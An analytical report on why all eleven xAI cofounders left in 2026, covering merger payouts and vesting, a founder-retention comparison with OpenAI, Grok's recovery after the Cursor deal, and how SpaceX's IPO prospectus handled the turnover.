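### Turnover at Musk's companies

Other journalists saw the exits as normal for a company run by Musk. The Information argued in February that when he concentrates on a problem, people usually leave, because he either fires them or makes them miserable enough to quit. Executives were also leaving Tesla that week. Its reporter expected other senior people to leave xAI within weeks because Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress. This was a good forecast, as the other five cofounders were gone 45 days after Ba's announcement.

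Kay compared xAI with Tesla, as Musk himself had. In Kay's account, Musk ousted Tesla's cofounder and former chief executive Martin Eberhard in 2008, and another cofounder, Marc Tarpenning, followed. Tesla went through two more chief executives before Musk took the job, and it later became the world's most valuable car company. An engineer who worked there around its 2010 IPO recalled that Musk visited people's desks every week, asked them to explain their work, and got rid of anyone he thought was bluffing.

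The comparison is a poor guide to whether xAI would recover, because Tesla is famous partly for surviving. Tesla also had few competitors in electric cars, while xAI faced OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Kay that Musk was known for doing this sort of thing and succeeding, but might not be able to do so in AI.

Musk's habits also do little to explain the timing. He had controlled xAI since 2023, and only three cofounders left in its first thirty months. Nordeen's exit is especially surprising if Musk's habits drove people out, because Nordeen had already worked for him at Tesla and helped with the takeover of Twitter. A former colleague told Kay, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." Musk's management style probably made departures more likely, but something must have changed in early 2026 for eight people to leave in ten weeks.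 Two obvious candidates are the SpaceX merger and Musk's growing frustration with Grok.

### Money and vesting

Like Field, other writers linked the exits to money from the merger. Small noted that everyone involved would receive a windfall and that AI startups could raise money easily. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* predicted that more founders would soon cash in their stock options.

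The terms of the deal make this plausible. Investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, according to an unnamed source in Wang's (2026) Reuters report, *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*. The two options were worth the same, because the deal priced a SpaceX share at just under $527.

Ordinary employees could sell their shares back to xAI too, according to an email obtained by the Wall Street Journal and described in The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) mentions evidence that some did. A founder may therefore have been able to sell shares for cash in February, without waiting for the IPO.

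The size of each founder's stake is not public. Malik (2026) estimated that all SpaceX employees together owned about 5% of the company, worth around $88 billion, but did not give a figure for the founders alone. At the merger price, even 0.1% of xAI was worth $250 million, and 0.04% would have covered the $100 million that Zhang reportedly put into Epochal, ignoring tax.

It is also not public how much of their stock the founders had earned. Startup shares usually vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually, often over four years. On a four-year schedule, someone who joined in the spring or summer of 2023 would have earned between two-thirds and three-quarters of the original grant by February 2026, and would have given up the rest by leaving then.

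According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, SpaceX took over xAI's three share plans in the merger. People who stayed could presumably have kept earning shares, so founders had a financial reason to stay even though they already had enough money to leave.

Money also explains some exits much better than others. It has little bearing on those of Kosic, Szegedy and Yang. Kay reports that Wu's and Ba's roles had narrowed, which would be a reason to leave whatever their shares were worth. The money explanation fits Dai and Kroiss best, because they soon helped start a company. It probably does not explain why Zhang left.

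### A comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI also lost many of its founders early. When it launched in December 2015, it named eleven people, including Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Excluding Musk, as the xAI count does, five of the other ten remained three years later: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Diederik Kingma, Ba's coauthor on the Adam paper, was among those who had left.

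Sutskever and Schulman left OpenAI in 2024. Altman and Brockman still lead the company, and Zaremba was still there in 2025. OpenAI has therefore kept two or three of its ten cofounders after eleven years, while all eleven of xAI's cofounders left in less than three years.

Just before Yang's announcement, xAI was thirty months old and still had eight of its eleven cofounders, or 73%. At the same age, OpenAI had at most six of its ten. So for most of its life xAI kept its founders at least as well as OpenAI had, and it fell behind only in the last ten weeks.

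The gap at three years is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the five founders who stayed had been picked at random from the two companies' 21 founders, all five would have been at OpenAI only about 1.2% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the founders left independently, and at xAI they did not. Zhang, Dai and Kroiss left in the same month and then started a company together, and a single decision by Musk could change all the founders' jobs at once.

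OpenAI also differed from xAI in that it was a nonprofit for its first three years, with no shares to give its founders and no $250 billion merger. A comparison of only two companies can't separate the effects of Musk, the merger and the strong demand for AI researchers. It does show that losing half of a founding team in three years isn't unusual enough to signal failure, since OpenAI did so and went on to make ChatGPT.

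### New leaders, Cursor and Grok's recovery

Musk filled many of the gaps with people from his other companies. On 10 April, Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left at the same time. According to Kay, xAI had also brought in engineers from SpaceX and Tesla since February and cut dozens of jobs in image generation and on Macrohard, which became a joint project with Tesla.

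SpaceX turned to the startup Cursor for coding, and in April obtained the right either to buy it for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX announced the purchase on 16 June, four days after its IPO, and completed it on 14 August, paying entirely in shares. The price was nearly a quarter of xAI's valuation in the merger. Michael Truell, who ran Cursor, is now xAI's chief product officer.

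The two companies were already building models together by then. They planned to release the first in early July, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, and Grok 4.5 came out at about that time. Liu (2026) reports in *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* that Grok 4.5 was trained partly on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of Cursor data that recorded how programmers changed their code and worked with AI agents. Liu adds that Grok 4.3 had ranked only 17th among AI models in May.

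Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and scored 61 on an index that combines many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.3 had scored 38 and Grok 4.5 had scored 56. Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). It was more than 60% cheaper than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at list prices.

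In March, Musk hoped to catch up in coding by the middle of 2026. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in line with the leading models. By that measure, he was only a month or two late. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since August, so Grok may have fallen behind again by the end of the year.

This recovery is good evidence that xAI could compete without the cofounders who left. It is weaker evidence that their leaving did no harm, because xAI might have caught up sooner or more cheaply if they had stayed. Some of their work may also have gone into the later models. Liu notes that some people in the industry credit the Cursor deal for the improvement, but argues that computing power, data and training methods all contributed.

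Grok was already behind in coding when Zhang and Kroiss ran that work, so SpaceX might have wanted Cursor even if both had stayed. The $60 billion therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost of the departures either.

### The IPO and its prospectus

In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors in general terms about losing staff. It wrote that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" as it tried to expand its AI business. It said that engineers had been hard to recruit, especially for AI, and that losing a significant number of them could do serious harm. It also listed "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" among the problems that could arise during a period of change, along with product delays and technical setbacks.

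All eleven cofounders had left by then, so SpaceX was presenting as a possibility something that had already happened. It acknowledged "changes in personnel" but described its reorganisation as part of the normal maturing of a fast-growing AI company, an explanation similar to the one Musk gave for the exits in February.

SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, complained about these omissions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In a letter of 16 June, it objected that SpaceX had mentioned neither the cofounders' departures nor Musk's post about rebuilding xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company.

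SOC also argued that the exits might call for an impairment test, in which a company checks whether an asset is still worth the value in its accounts. This argument is weaker because most of xAI's $250 billion valuation was never in SpaceX's accounts to write down. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX accounted for the merger as a deal within one group. Under US accounting rules, the buyer in such a deal generally records assets at their old book value instead of the purchase price. SpaceX's total assets at the end of March were only $102 billion.

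SpaceX went public on 12 June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Nolan had reported that it was aiming for June. It raised $75 billion, while reports in February had suggested up to $50 billion. The departures therefore did not delay the IPO or obviously shrink it.

But the IPO is a poor measure of how much the departures hurt xAI. Small had warned that the IPO could suffer if Grok fell behind, yet investors bought the shares even though Grok ranked 17th a month before the listing. If a weak Grok did not deter them, the loss of the people who built it was unlikely to.

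Investors also had much to consider besides the turnover. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argued that SpaceX's valuation depended more on future growth and deference to Musk than on the existing business. The AI unit, which includes X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17% of SpaceX's revenue, and made an operating loss of $2.5 billion. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reported that SpaceX singled out the loss of Musk as a major risk but had no insurance against it.

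Even a large drop in xAI's value would have been hard to see in SpaceX's price. If the departures had cut xAI's value by a fifth, or $50 billion, the loss would have been less than 3% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation. Nobody knows what investors would have paid if the cofounders had stayed.

By 25 July, SpaceX had lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to a headline from Yicai, the Chinese news outlet that published Liu's article. This fall is no better than the successful IPO as a measure of how much the cofounders' departures hurt the company, because they had all left months before the listing and investors knew it.
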